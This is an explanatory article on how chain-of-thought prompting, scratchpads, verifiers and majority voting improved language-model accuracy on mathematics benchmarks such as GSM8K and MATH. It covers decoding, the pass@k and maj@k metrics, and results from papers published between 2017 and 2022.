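# Chain-of-thought prompting, scratchpads and majority voting: how language models reason better without retraining

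## How a language model answers a mathematics question

Chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting make a trained language model more accurate on mathematics problems without changing the model itself. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user words the input so that the model writes intermediate steps in ordinary language before its answer. In majority voting, the user runs the model several times on the same question and keeps the most common final answer. Researchers call such techniques inference-time methods, where inference means using a trained model.

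### Tokens and forward passes

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens. A token is often a whole word, sometimes part of a word or a single character. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Given a sequence, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "23 − 20 =", a good model puts most of the probability on "3".

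A language model runs a computation called a forward pass to predict each next token. It turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list, drawing on the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The number of layers is fixed, so a hard question gets no more layers per token than an easy one. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) gives 96 layers for GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, 126 for the largest Llama 3.1 model and 61 for DeepSeek-V3.

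To produce a whole answer, the program runs in a loop. It picks one token, appends it to the sequence and starts another forward pass on the longer sequence, until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. In symbols, the probability of an answer y₁…yₙ to a question x is a product with one factor for each pass:

Pr(y₁…yₙ | x) = Pr(y₁ | x) × Pr(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × Pr(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

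Each pass therefore takes as input the question and everything the model has written so far. Once the model has written "23 − 20 = 3", later passes can use the 3. A model that answers at once has no intermediate results to use and must compute the first token of its answer from the question in a single pass through the layers. Written mistakes also become input, and Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) observed in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that the models of that time seldom recovered once a solution went off course.

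### Training, fine-tuning and prompting

The model's weights, which are set by training, determine what each layer computes. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. In pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, the model processes an enormous body of text, and at each position the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more probable. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further in the same way, using a smaller, chosen set of texts. For instance, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 7,500 school problems with worked solutions, going through the full set 20 times.

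Prompting does not change the model's weights. The user writes a text, called the prompt, and the model continues it. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples before the new question, so that the most likely continuation is an answer in the same style. The examples are only input, so if the next prompt omits them, the model behaves as it did before.

If a model's accuracy improves after fine-tuning, some of the gain may come from what it learned in the extra training. But rewriting the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so if that improves accuracy, the model was already capable of the higher score.

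### Greedy decoding and sampling

A forward pass produces a probability for each possible next token, and a decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. The full solution may still not be the most probable one, because, as Xiao and Zhu point out, the best choice at one step can rule out a continuation that would have been better overall.

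Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The model gives each candidate token i a score uᵢ, and the sampler converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 these become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At T = 2 they flatten to about 47%, 33% and 19%. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which is why researchers call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

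Two sampled runs may diverge at a single token, after which each continues from its own text. Experimenters usually choose the temperature to suit the number of attempts. Cobbe and colleagues used temperature 0 for a single guess and 0.7 for a hundred. For Google's mathematical model Minerva, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues decoded greedily for one solution and sampled at 0.6 for many (*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022).

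### One problem, put to a model in three ways

The best-known illustration of these prompts is in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022), which sets two versions of a few-shot prompt side by side. The version below rewords their example and has one solved problem, whereas their main arithmetic experiments used eight. The new question, about apples, takes two steps to solve.

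With bare answers, the prompt reads:

> Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. How many balls does he have now? The answer is 11.
>
> A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and then buys 6 more. How many apples does it have now?

The example prompts the model to continue with "The answer is", followed by a number. Researchers use this direct answer as the baseline for measuring the gain from written steps.

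With written steps, only the solved example changes:

> Roger owns 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. How many balls does he have now? Roger starts with 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11.
>
> A cafeteria starts the day with 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and then buys 6. How many apples are there now?

Now a fitting continuation would be "The cafeteria uses 20 of its 23 apples, which leaves 3. 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9." The prompt contains an example with a worked solution, but no explanation of how to solve the apple problem and no instruction to reason.

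For a vote, the user keeps the second prompt, sets the temperature above zero and runs the model several times. Five sampled solutions might look like this (they are invented, to show the procedure):

> 23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9.
>
> 20 of the 23 apples go to lunch. 23 − 20 = 3. The answer is 3.
>
> With the new apples there are 23 + 6 = 29. 29 − 20 = 9. The answer is 9.
>
> They had 23 and bought 6. 23 + 6 = 29. The answer is 29.
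>
> 20 + 6 = 26. The answer is 26.

The program discards the steps and counts the final answers. Two of the five solutions reach 9 by different routes, and no other answer occurs twice, so the program chooses 9. This method is usually called majority voting, although it is strictly a plurality vote because the most common answer doesn't need more than half the votes.

### GSM8K and MATH

Many of the early results for these methods are scores on two benchmarks (collections of test problems with reference answers), both published in 2021.

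Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems written by people, with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. That makes 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, so each person gets 6. Because the arithmetic is easy, the difficulty lies in reading the question properly and putting the steps in order.

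Checking an answer means comparing the model's number with the reference answer. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026), for example, takes the last number in the generated text and requires it to match the reference exactly. This check ignores the steps, so a model can get credit for a faulty solution that happens to reach the right number.

The reference answer can also be wrong. One of the three sample problems in the GSM8K paper describes a party where three people drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, from a stock of 36. They drink 22 in total, which leaves 14. The printed solution adds an extra 3 by mistake, gets 25 and gives 11 as the final answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found more such cases, including an ambiguous question that 107 of 134 models answered according to the more natural reading, while the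 reference answer followed the other one.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents a harder dataset, MATH, with 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty. In one sample problem, the solver must find how many different pairs Tom can pick from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles. The answer is 7, because there is one all-yellow pair and six pairs of two different colours.

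Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 MATH problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who dislikes mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. Skuse writes in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that the average computer science PhD student scores around 40% on MATH, but that figure is one person's result on 20 problems.

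Answers in MATH are harder to check because they can be fractions, roots or whole expressions. Each reference solution puts its final answer inside a "boxed" command in the typesetting language LaTeX. The checker standardises the notation before comparing the boxed answers, so 0.5 and 1/2 count as equal. Lewkowycz and colleagues used a computer algebra program, which also treats 1/√3 and √3/3 as equal. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*, which uses the 1,324 test problems of the highest level, offers both kinds of check and a third, in which another language model judges whether two answers agree. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) still uses a simple matching rule that misses some equivalent forms. Small differences between the MATH scores in two papers may therefore come from the checkers.

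*RIMO* (2025) reports that the leading models now score above 95% on GSM8K and above 90% on MATH. Researchers call such benchmarks saturated, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) explains as meaning that scores are too high to distinguish one model from another. Flawed questions also keep the highest realistic score on GSM8K below 100%. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) reviewed 300 of its questions and rejected 26 as badly posed, including one that mentions ten cattle stalls in its first sentence and twenty in its second.

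Stanford HAI's much higher figure, 42% invalid questions, comes from a misreading. The number is a "Precision@50", which *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) defines as the share of confirmed errors among the 50 questions that a detection method ranked as most suspicious, not among all the questions in GSM8K.

GSM8K and MATH are poor benchmarks for comparing the best models of 2026. They are still the right ones for this history because papers from 2021 and 2022 reported their results on them, and scores then were far below the maximum.

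### Three ways to count right answers

When a model answers each problem several times, "accuracy" can mean more than one thing. The table shows invented answers to four problems, with five samples each. Problem A is the cafeteria question.

| Problem | Correct answer | Five sampled answers | Correct samples | Most frequent answer | Any sample correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9, 3, 9, 29, 26 | 2 | 9 (right) | yes |
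| B | 150 | 135, 135, 150, 135, 120 | 1 | 135 (wrong) | yes |
| C | 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 5 | 7 (right) | yes |
| D | 12 | 10, 15, 10, 8, 10 | 0 | 10 (wrong) | no |

Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single sample. Here 8 of the 20 samples are correct, so pass@1 is 40%. Greedy decoding produces only one output per problem, so pass@1 is the share of problems the model gets right.

maj@k is the accuracy when the most frequent answer among k samples is taken as the final answer. That answer is right for two of the four questions, A and C, so maj@5 is 50%. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this maj1@k, and Xiao and Zhu call it cons@k, where "cons" stands for consensus.

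The share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct is pass@k. Three of the four problems qualify, so pass@5 is 75%. Cobbe and colleagues called the same quantity test@N. When there are more samples than k, researchers average over all the ways of choosing k of them. For a problem with n samples, c of them correct, the formula in Xiao and Zhu is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

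where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. For problem A and k = 2 there are ten possible pairs, three of them contain only wrong answers, and the value is 0.7. The benchmark score is the mean of these values over all problems.

Problem B shows why maj@k and pass@k differ. The correct answer is among the samples but loses the vote, and a user with a new question would not know which of the five answers to pick. So maj@k measures a procedure that anyone can carry out without an answer key, whereas pass@k measures what a perfect selector could achieve. Current papers therefore report pass@k cautiously. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) gives GPT-5.6-Sol a pass@4 above 90% on every corrected benchmark subset, but treats the average over single attempts as the better guide to how reliable one attempt is.

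A difference between two scores can be given in percentage points or as a percentage change, which is relative to the starting score. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the smallest version of GPT-2 solved 5.4% of MATH and a version about fifteen times as large solved 6.9%. That is a gain of 1.5 percentage points. Their table also lists it as "+28%", the change relative to the smaller model's score. A reader who mistook that for percentage points would think the larger model solved about a third of the dataset.

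## Written steps before 2022: worked solutions, early GPT-3 users and scratchpads

Researchers got language models to write out their steps several years before chain-of-thought prompting. Most fine-tuned the models on worked solutions. In 2020, GPT-3 users became the first to ask for steps in the prompt alone, and they mostly shared individual examples on blogs and social media.

### Algebra problems with worked solutions

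In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Ling, Yogatama and colleagues published about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a written solution, or rationale. They took about 34,000 from practice questions for graduate admission tests such as the GMAT, and crowdworkers wrote the rest. One problem is to find the probability that two cards drawn from a pack of 52 are both kings. In the rationale, the writer counts the possible pairs (1,326), then the pairs of kings (6), and divides the second number by the first to get 1/221.

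The rationales were meant to make learning easier. Getting from a question to its answer can take a long series of calculations, and a training procedure given only the answer must search for the whole series at once. A rationale supplies intermediate results, so the procedure only has to find the short calculation that leads to the next one.

Their model was a recurrent neural network, an older and far smaller kind of model than GPT-3. It generated a series of instructions, some of which wrote the next word of the rationale, while others did arithmetic in ordinary code and stored the result. The model chose an option from A to E only after finishing the rationale. Some earlier systems gave an answer first and then an explanation, which therefore could not affect the answer.

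The model got 36.4% of 250 test problems right. Standard recurrent networks scored between 20% and 21%, about the same as guessing among five options. The difference doesn't measure how much written steps help, because the standard networks also wrote a rationale first but lacked the built-in arithmetic. Ling and colleagues state that the model could not learn the task without rationales, but they give no score for that version. The model mostly solved problems that take one or two operations, such as finding how many cakes make 120 slices at 10 slices each.

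### Fine-tuning GPT-3 on GSM8K solutions

By 2021 an ordinary language model could write a readable worked solution. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on the solutions in GSM8K. A model with 6 billion weights solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote a full solution first, and 5.2% when they fine-tuned it to give only the final answer.

Some of that fourfold difference may come from a calculator. The models made many arithmetic mistakes, so Cobbe and colleagues annotated each calculation in the training solutions, such as 8*12. Whenever a fine-tuned model wrote such an annotation, a calculator program computed the result and inserted it in place of the model's next tokens. A model that goes straight to the final answer writes no intermediate calculations, so the calculator can rarely help it.

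### Choosing among 100 solutions with a verifier

The main proposal of the GSM8K paper was a verifier, a separately trained model that scores candidate solutions so that a program can pick the best. Cobbe and colleagues built it in three stages:

1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model, the generator, for two passes through the 7,500 training problems.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem from the generator, and label each one correct if its final answer matches the reference.
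3. Train a second model, the verifier, on these roughly 750,000 labelled solutions, so that it outputs the probability that a solution is correct.

For a new problem, the generator produces 100 solutions at temperature 0.7, the verifier scores them all, and the program returns the one with the highest score.

The generator is trained for only two passes because the 100 samples need to differ from one another. With more passes, the accuracy of a single guess kept rising, but pass@100 soon fell as the model became overconfident and explored fewer approaches. This matters because the verifier can only pick a correct solution if the generator has produced one.

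With the full training set, the 6-billion-weight model and its verifier slightly outscored a fine-tuned 175-billion-weight GPT-3 that gave one answer per problem. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. When the training set was small, the verifier did not help.

It is less clear how well the verifier checked the reasoning. Its training labels depended only on the final answer, so some solutions with faulty reasoning counted as correct. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that verifiers often relied on fairly coarse signs of a good solution rather than checking it thoroughly.

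For the 6-billion-weight model, accuracy rose as more solutions were sampled, up to about 400 per problem, and then began to fall. A bigger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution, but also a wrong one that the verifier scores highly.

Cobbe and colleagues improved results further by taking a majority vote among the highest-ranked solutions instead of returning only the top one. With 100 samples, voting among the top three to five worked best, and with 3,200 samples, about the top 30. This was a form of majority voting in October 2021, except that a trained verifier selected which solutions counted. The sampling, ranking and voting all happen at inference time, but the method requires training both a fine-tuned generator and the verifier.

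### Lower scores with written solutions on MATH

Seven months before GSM8K appeared, Hendrycks and colleagues found that a model was less accurate on MATH when it wrote out a solution before answering. They fine-tuned GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on problems followed half the time by "Final Answer:" and a bare answer, and half the time by "Full Solution:" and a worked solution. The phrase at the end of the prompt then determined which one the model wrote.

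The largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 6.9% when it answered directly and 5.3% when it wrote a solution first. On 5,000 test problems, that is about 80 fewer correct answers, too many to be explained by chance. This comparison is in one respect cleaner than the one on GSM8K, because only the prompt changed, apart from a small difference in decoding settings, whereas Cobbe and colleagues compared two separately fine-tuned models.

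Hendrycks and colleagues suspected a snowballing effect, in which an early mistake in a solution throws off everything the model writes after it. Their printed examples make this plausible. GPT-2 wrote correct LaTeX and steps that looked relevant, but many steps did not follow from one another, and sometimes a wrong argument ended in the right answer.

GPT-2 also had trouble using correct steps. In another experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues gave a version with 0.7 billion weights part of the reference solution as a hint. Even when given the entire solution except the final answer, it solved only about 40% of the problems, although in many cases the answer followed immediately from the preceding text.

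They concluded that solutions help in training, even if they don't yet help in answering. A model trained on both solutions and bare answers scored 6.9%, against 6.3% for one trained only on bare answers. But the difference of 0.6 percentage points is only about 30 problems, so it could easily be chance.

Three differences could explain why written steps helped on GSM8K but hurt on MATH. The GSM8K model was four times as large, it had a calculator, and its problems were much easier. Any of these would make each step more reliable, and neither experiment separates their effects. Hendrycks and colleagues expected that written solutions could raise accuracy once models "no longer confuse themselves by their own generations".

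They didn't test this on GPT-3, the largest model available, which has 175 billion weights. Its prompt contained eight problems with only their final answers, because full solutions would have taken up too much space, and it could write at most 20 tokens. GPT-3 scored 5.2%. The negative result therefore comes from a model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's weights.

### GPT-3 users ask for steps

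Some GPT-3 users had been asking the model to work in steps since 2020. Many of them used it through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on it. In *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, Zachary Robertson described getting GPT-3 to add up the items in a list by recursion, which repeatedly reduces a task to a smaller version of itself. He called the idea unoriginal and the method slow, and thought any patient person could reproduce the results in an hour. A Twitter user called KaryoKleptid posted dialogues from AI Dungeon in which GPT-3 broke mathematics problems into steps or tried possible answers one by one.

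In advice reproduced in *Misc. GPT-3 Information*, the writer Gwern Branwen suggested that users set a task as a multi-step process, such as a dialogue. His explanation, which researchers would later give too, was that GPT-3 can only solve what fits into one forward pass. A problem may need too many sequential steps for one pass, even if the model can manage each step separately.

These finds are weak evidence. In the cited demonstrations a person guided the model through the procedure, and someone who knows the right method can easily steer a dialogue towards it. AI Dungeon was also a poor place to test GPT-3. On 2 August 2020 the game's developer, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), warned that the first reply to any custom prompt came from GPT-2. Later replies came from a model the company had fine-tuned for the game. The dialogues therefore show that a model of this kind could sometimes follow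 a procedure, but not how often it could do so or how much the unmodified GPT-3 would have gained.

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (February 2021), Reynolds and McDonell tried to turn this folklore into a method. They argued that the examples in a few-shot prompt mostly help the model identify which task the user wants, out of those it has already learned, and often teach it nothing new. In their view, a well-worded prompt without examples may indicate the task just as well.

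They measured only translation from French to English. With a GPT-3 model of about 13 billion weights, a prompt with just the names of the two languages scored 33.3 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. The original GPT-3 prompt format with ten examples scored 27.9 in their own test. The evidence is mixed, because OpenAI had reported 38.3 with 64 examples, and on a smaller model the original format with ten examples beat the bare prompt.

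Reynolds and McDonell wanted GPT-3 to reason without a human guiding it. They thought it had already learned many procedures for working through problems, so a general phrase might be enough to start one. They suggested "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" and pointed out that the steps must come before the answer, because if the model answers first, everything it writes afterwards only rationalises that answer.

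A free-form solution also makes the answer harder to find. They let the model write and, after each token, checked the probability the model assigned to the phrase "Thus, the correct answer is" coming next. When that probability peaked, they inserted the phrase and had the model complete it.

Reynolds and McDonell had the idea of prompting for steps, but they reported no accuracy figures to show that it helped, and GPT-3 got their own mathematics example wrong. The prompt defines f(x) = x*x, asks for f(f(3)) and adds the sentence about splitting the problem into steps. GPT-3 correctly worked out that f(3) is 9 but then gave the final answer as 27 instead of 9 × 9 = 81. In another example, which added the same sentence to a word-analogy question from a school test, GPT-3 wrote a sensible four-step plan for answering such questions but didn't give an answer.

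### A scratchpad for adding 29 and 57

In *Show Your Work*, published in November 2021, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues tested written steps on tasks with an exact procedure. Language models of the time were bad at such tasks. They could write a short computer program and then fail to predict its output. The researchers, most of them at Google, wrote out the intermediate results of a procedure as text in a fixed format and trained models to produce this text, called a scratchpad, before the answer.

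Their example is 29 + 57. The model writes a marker that opens the scratchpad, then the first four lines below, then a closing marker and the answer. C stands for the carry, and spaces separate the digits so that each digit is its own token.

| Line the model writes | What the line records |
|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | The problem, with nothing added yet and a carry of 0 |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | 9 + 7 = 16, so 6 goes after the comma and the carry is 1. The 9 and the 7 are gone. |
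| , 8 6 C: 0 | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, which goes in front of the 6. No digits remain to be added. |
| 0 8 6 | The last carry, 0, goes in front of the result |
| 8 6 | The answer, without the leading zero |

A model that answers directly has to write the 8 first, so it must work out within one forward pass that the units produce a carry. With longer numbers, a carry can run through every column, as in 99,999 + 1, and then the first digit depends on the last. The scratchpad starts with the units, as children do at school, and each line only requires adding two digits and a carry and copying the rest.

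### Why a scratchpad should help

Nye and colleagues expected scratchpads to help partly because they let the model do more computation on longer problems. A longer sum needs more scratchpad tokens, and the model runs another forward pass for each one.

The scratchpad also serves as memory, since later passes can read the digits, the carry and the place in the procedure from the text.

They also argue that writing down intermediate results rounds off small errors. Inside the network, an intermediate result is a list of numbers that may be slightly off, and these errors can build up in a long calculation. Writing the result down forces the model to choose a token. If the model favours 6 with some uncertainty and writes "6", the text contains an ordinary 6, without the uncertainty. This helps only if the token is right, because a wrong digit is passed on just as exactly as a correct one, which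 is the snowballing that Hendrycks and colleagues suspected.

Nye and colleagues could also read the scratchpads, see which mistakes were common and change the format to prevent them.

### Addition with more digits than in training

For the addition experiment, Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models of between 2 million and 1 billion weights on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits. Some models trained with scratchpads and the others only on problems and answers. Above a certain size, the models with scratchpads solved new sums of the same lengths, while the models without scratchpads did not master the task even at 1 billion weights.

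They also tested the models on nine- and ten-digit numbers, which were longer than any in the training data. The models without scratchpads failed completely. With scratchpads, accuracy improved steadily as the models got larger. This is better evidence that the models had learned a procedure, because patterns picked up from shorter sums would be little help with longer ones.

Another possible explanation for the gain is that the model learns more from each training example, because a scratchpad shows it every intermediate result. To check this, Nye and colleagues took a model trained with scratchpads and trained it further to answer directly. They saw no significant benefit over a model that had never trained on scratchpads. This suggests the model needs to write the steps when it answers, although the further training might also have erased some of what the scratchpads taught.

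### Polynomials and simple programs

The next task was to evaluate a polynomial such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. The scratchpad gives the value of each term (−7, 7 and 5) and then the total, 5. Nye and colleagues tested one model with a few-shot prompt of four solved examples and fine-tuned a smaller one on 10,000 polynomials.

They then moved on to running programs, generating small Python programs with loops and conditions and asking for the output on a given input. One of these programs sets a counter to 2, then repeatedly doubles its input and lowers the counter by 1 until the counter reaches 0. For an input of 8, the output is 32. The scratchpad is a trace that repeats each line of the program as it runs and gives the value of every variable after it. In the trace for this example, the input would go from 8 to 16 to 32 while the counter goes from 2 to 0.

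| Task | Model and method | Direct answer | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | 137 billion weights, few-shot prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials | 8 billion weights, fine-tuned | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Generated programs | 137 billion weights, few-shot prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
| Generated programs | 137 billion weights, fine-tuned | 20% | 41.5% |

The 26.5% deserves less weight than the other figures because Nye and colleagues changed the scoring rule after seeing the model's output. They first looked for a variable named "output" in the last line of the trace. But with three examples in the prompt, the model kept using the program's own name for it, v0, so its accuracy was close to zero. They then accepted the value under v0 as well. This seems reasonable, since a direct answer is just a value and needs no variable name.

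### Real programs, with little training data and with more

The hardest test used human-written programs from MBPP, a collection of 1,000 short Python problems. These programs handle text and lists, call library functions and sometimes call themselves. Each comes with three test inputs, and a model got credit for a task only if it predicted all three outputs correctly. Nye and colleagues kept the 212 test tasks whose traces were at most 512 tokens, short enough for the model to write.

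At first, the scratchpad reduced the number of tasks solved. After fine-tuning on 374 training tasks, the 137-billion-weight model solved 10.3% of the test tasks (about 22) with direct answers but only 5.1% (about 11) with scratchpad traces. A task counted as solved only if the model got all three outputs right for the same program. When each test input was counted separately, traces did slightly better, with 24.6% correct against 22.0% for direct answers.

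Nye and colleagues then made more training data by asking the model to write 80 programs for each training task, running them and discarding any that crashed. They could use programs that failed to solve their task, because running them still gave a correct record of what they did. This added about 17,000 programs. After training on them, the model with traces solved 17.3% of the test tasks, while the share solved by direct answers fell to 5.1%.

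They offer no firm explanation for the fall. One plausible reason for the difference is that a trace shows what each line does, so even a faulty program gives the model many correct examples of how code runs. With direct answers, the model sees only the program, its input and an output that may have little to do with the original task.

The model reached its best result, 26.6%, after further training on two more datasets: about 670,000 traces of programs people had submitted to coding contests and similar problem sets, and about 9 million single-line Python examples. For nearly all the tasks it solved, the model also got every line of all three traces right. Nye and colleagues did not train a direct-answer model on these datasets, so comparing 17.3% with 5.1% better measures what the scratchpad added.

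### How much came from prompting

Most of these gains needed fine-tuning. All the models in the addition experiment had trained on sums, and all the scores on real programs come from models that had trained on programs. Only the few-shot tests on polynomials and generated programs left the model's weights unchanged. In those tests, the scratchpad added 11.3 percentage points on polynomials and 15.5 on generated programs, the latter under the changed scoring rule. Those are large gains for a change of prompt, but the tasks were narrow, and the examples showed the model the exact format to copy.

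Fine-tuning also made the model with the best traces worse at writing programs, a risk that prompting avoids. With 80 attempts at each MBPP problem, the fine-tuned model solved 54% of them, compared with 62% for the original model.

A more basic limitation of scratchpads was that someone had to know the procedure in advance and design a format for it, or have a computer that could record the steps automatically. That works for addition and for Python, but a word problem about apples in a cafeteria has no standard set of steps to record. Nye and colleagues suggested using reinforcement learning to let models learn for themselves what to write. A model would earn a reward for each correct answer, and the reward would be smaller the more scratchpad tokens it had used.

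## Chain-of-thought prompting in 2022

In January 2022, Wei and colleagues replaced the scratchpad's fixed format with steps in ordinary language. Instead of fine-tuning the model, they put a few worked examples in the prompt. The first version of their paper reported results only for LaMDA, a Google language model. Later versions added Google's much larger PaLM, then GPT-3, and finally two more models.

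### Eight worked examples

Wei and colleagues put together eight short examples, each with a question, steps written out by hand and an answer. In one of them, Michael has 58 golf balls and loses 23 on Tuesday and 2 more on Wednesday. The steps are 58 − 23 = 35 and then 35 − 2 = 33, and the example ends with "The answer is 33."

None of the eight examples takes more than two calculations, so a model had to write longer solutions than any in its prompt to solve the harder GSM8K problems. Wei and colleagues did not adjust the examples to raise the scores. They used the same eight for every arithmetic test except AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems that Ling and colleagues published in 2017. For AQuA, they used four examples from its training data.

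Wei and colleagues compared prompts with and without the steps on five families of models:

- LaMDA, in five sizes from 0.4 to 137 billion weights
- PaLM, with 8, 62 or 540 billion weights
- GPT-3, in four sizes that they presumed to run from 0.35 to 175 billion weights, all in versions that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions
- UL2, a Google model with 20 billion weights
- Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code

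They used greedy decoding throughout, so each model gave one solution per problem.

### GSM8K scores against a trained verifier

On GSM8K, the largest PaLM model solved 17.9% of the problems with direct answers and 56.9% with a chain of thought. (Some later papers give the second figure as 56.5%.) Codex rose from 19.7% to 63.1% and GPT-3 from 15.6% to 46.9%. LaMDA rose only from 6.5% to 14.3%, and UL2 hardly changed.

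The previous best score was 55%, from the fine-tuned GPT-3 with a verifier. That system had a calculator, so the fair comparison is with the 58.6% that PaLM scores when a program redoes the arithmetic in its steps. *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought* (Wei and Zhou, 2022) makes this comparison.

PaLM's lead of 3.6 percentage points is weak evidence that prompting beats training a verifier, because it amounts to fewer than 50 of the 1,319 problems in the released test set and PaLM has three times as many weights as GPT-3. The difference in effort is more impressive. The older system needed 7,500 training problems, two trained models and many sampled solutions per question, whereas PaLM needed eight examples and one solution per question. Fine-tuned GPT-3 without the verifier had scored only 33%.

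### Large gains on long problems, none on one-step problems

The table shows the results of the largest PaLM and GPT-3 models on the other arithmetic tests. SingleOp, SingleEq, AddSub and MultiArith are the four parts of a collection called MAWPS.

| Test | PaLM, direct answer | PaLM, steps | GPT-3, direct answer | GPT-3, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 17.9% | 56.9% | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| MultiArith | 42.2% | 94.7% | 33.8% | 91.7% |
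| AQuA | 25.2% | 35.8% | 24.8% | 35.8% |
| SVAMP | 69.4% | 79.0% | 65.7% | 68.9% |
| ASDiv | 72.1% | 73.9% | 70.3% | 71.3% |
| SingleEq | 86.5% | 92.3% | 82.7% | 86.6% |
| AddSub | 93.9% | 91.9% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| SingleOp | 94.1% | 94.1% | 90.9% | 88.8% |

In a typical SingleOp problem, someone puts 7 more bottle caps into a box that already has 7. There is no intermediate result to write down, and writing out steps left PaLM's score unchanged and slightly lowered GPT-3's. In a typical MultiArith problem, a cafeteria orders 42 red apples and 7 green ones, 9 students want fruit, and the model must find how many apples are left over. Writing out steps raised scores on MultiArith by more than 50 percentage points. SingleOp also left less room for improvement, since PaLM already solved 94% of its problems without them.

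Newer models show a similar split. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), writing out the steps raised three models' scores by an average of 61 percentage points on GSM8K, but by only about 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and about 1 on a set of school science questions.

Wei and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought prompting on questions that need everyday knowledge, with mixed results. PaLM's accuracy at judging whether sentences about sport were plausible rose from 80.5% to 95.4%, compared with 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, PaLM gained less than 2 percentage points and GPT-3 lost 6.

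They had more success with an artificial task, joining the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". The examples contained only two-word names. When prompted to write out the steps, PaLM solved 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names. When prompted to answer directly, it solved almost none. Nye and colleagues had also seen a model handle longer addition problems than those in its examples, but only after fine-tuning.

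### Accuracy by model size

The appendix gives GSM8K scores for every size of model.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Direct answer | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 0.4 | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| LaMDA | 2 | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 0.35 | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6% | 46.9% |
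| PaLM | 8 | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Accuracy rose slowly with model size when models answered directly, but when they wrote out steps first, it stayed near zero for small models and then climbed steeply. All seven models with fewer than 10 billion weights did worse with steps than without them. Their solutions were fluent but did not make sense, and often repeated themselves or never reached a final answer. Part of the loss therefore came from answers the scoring program could not find.

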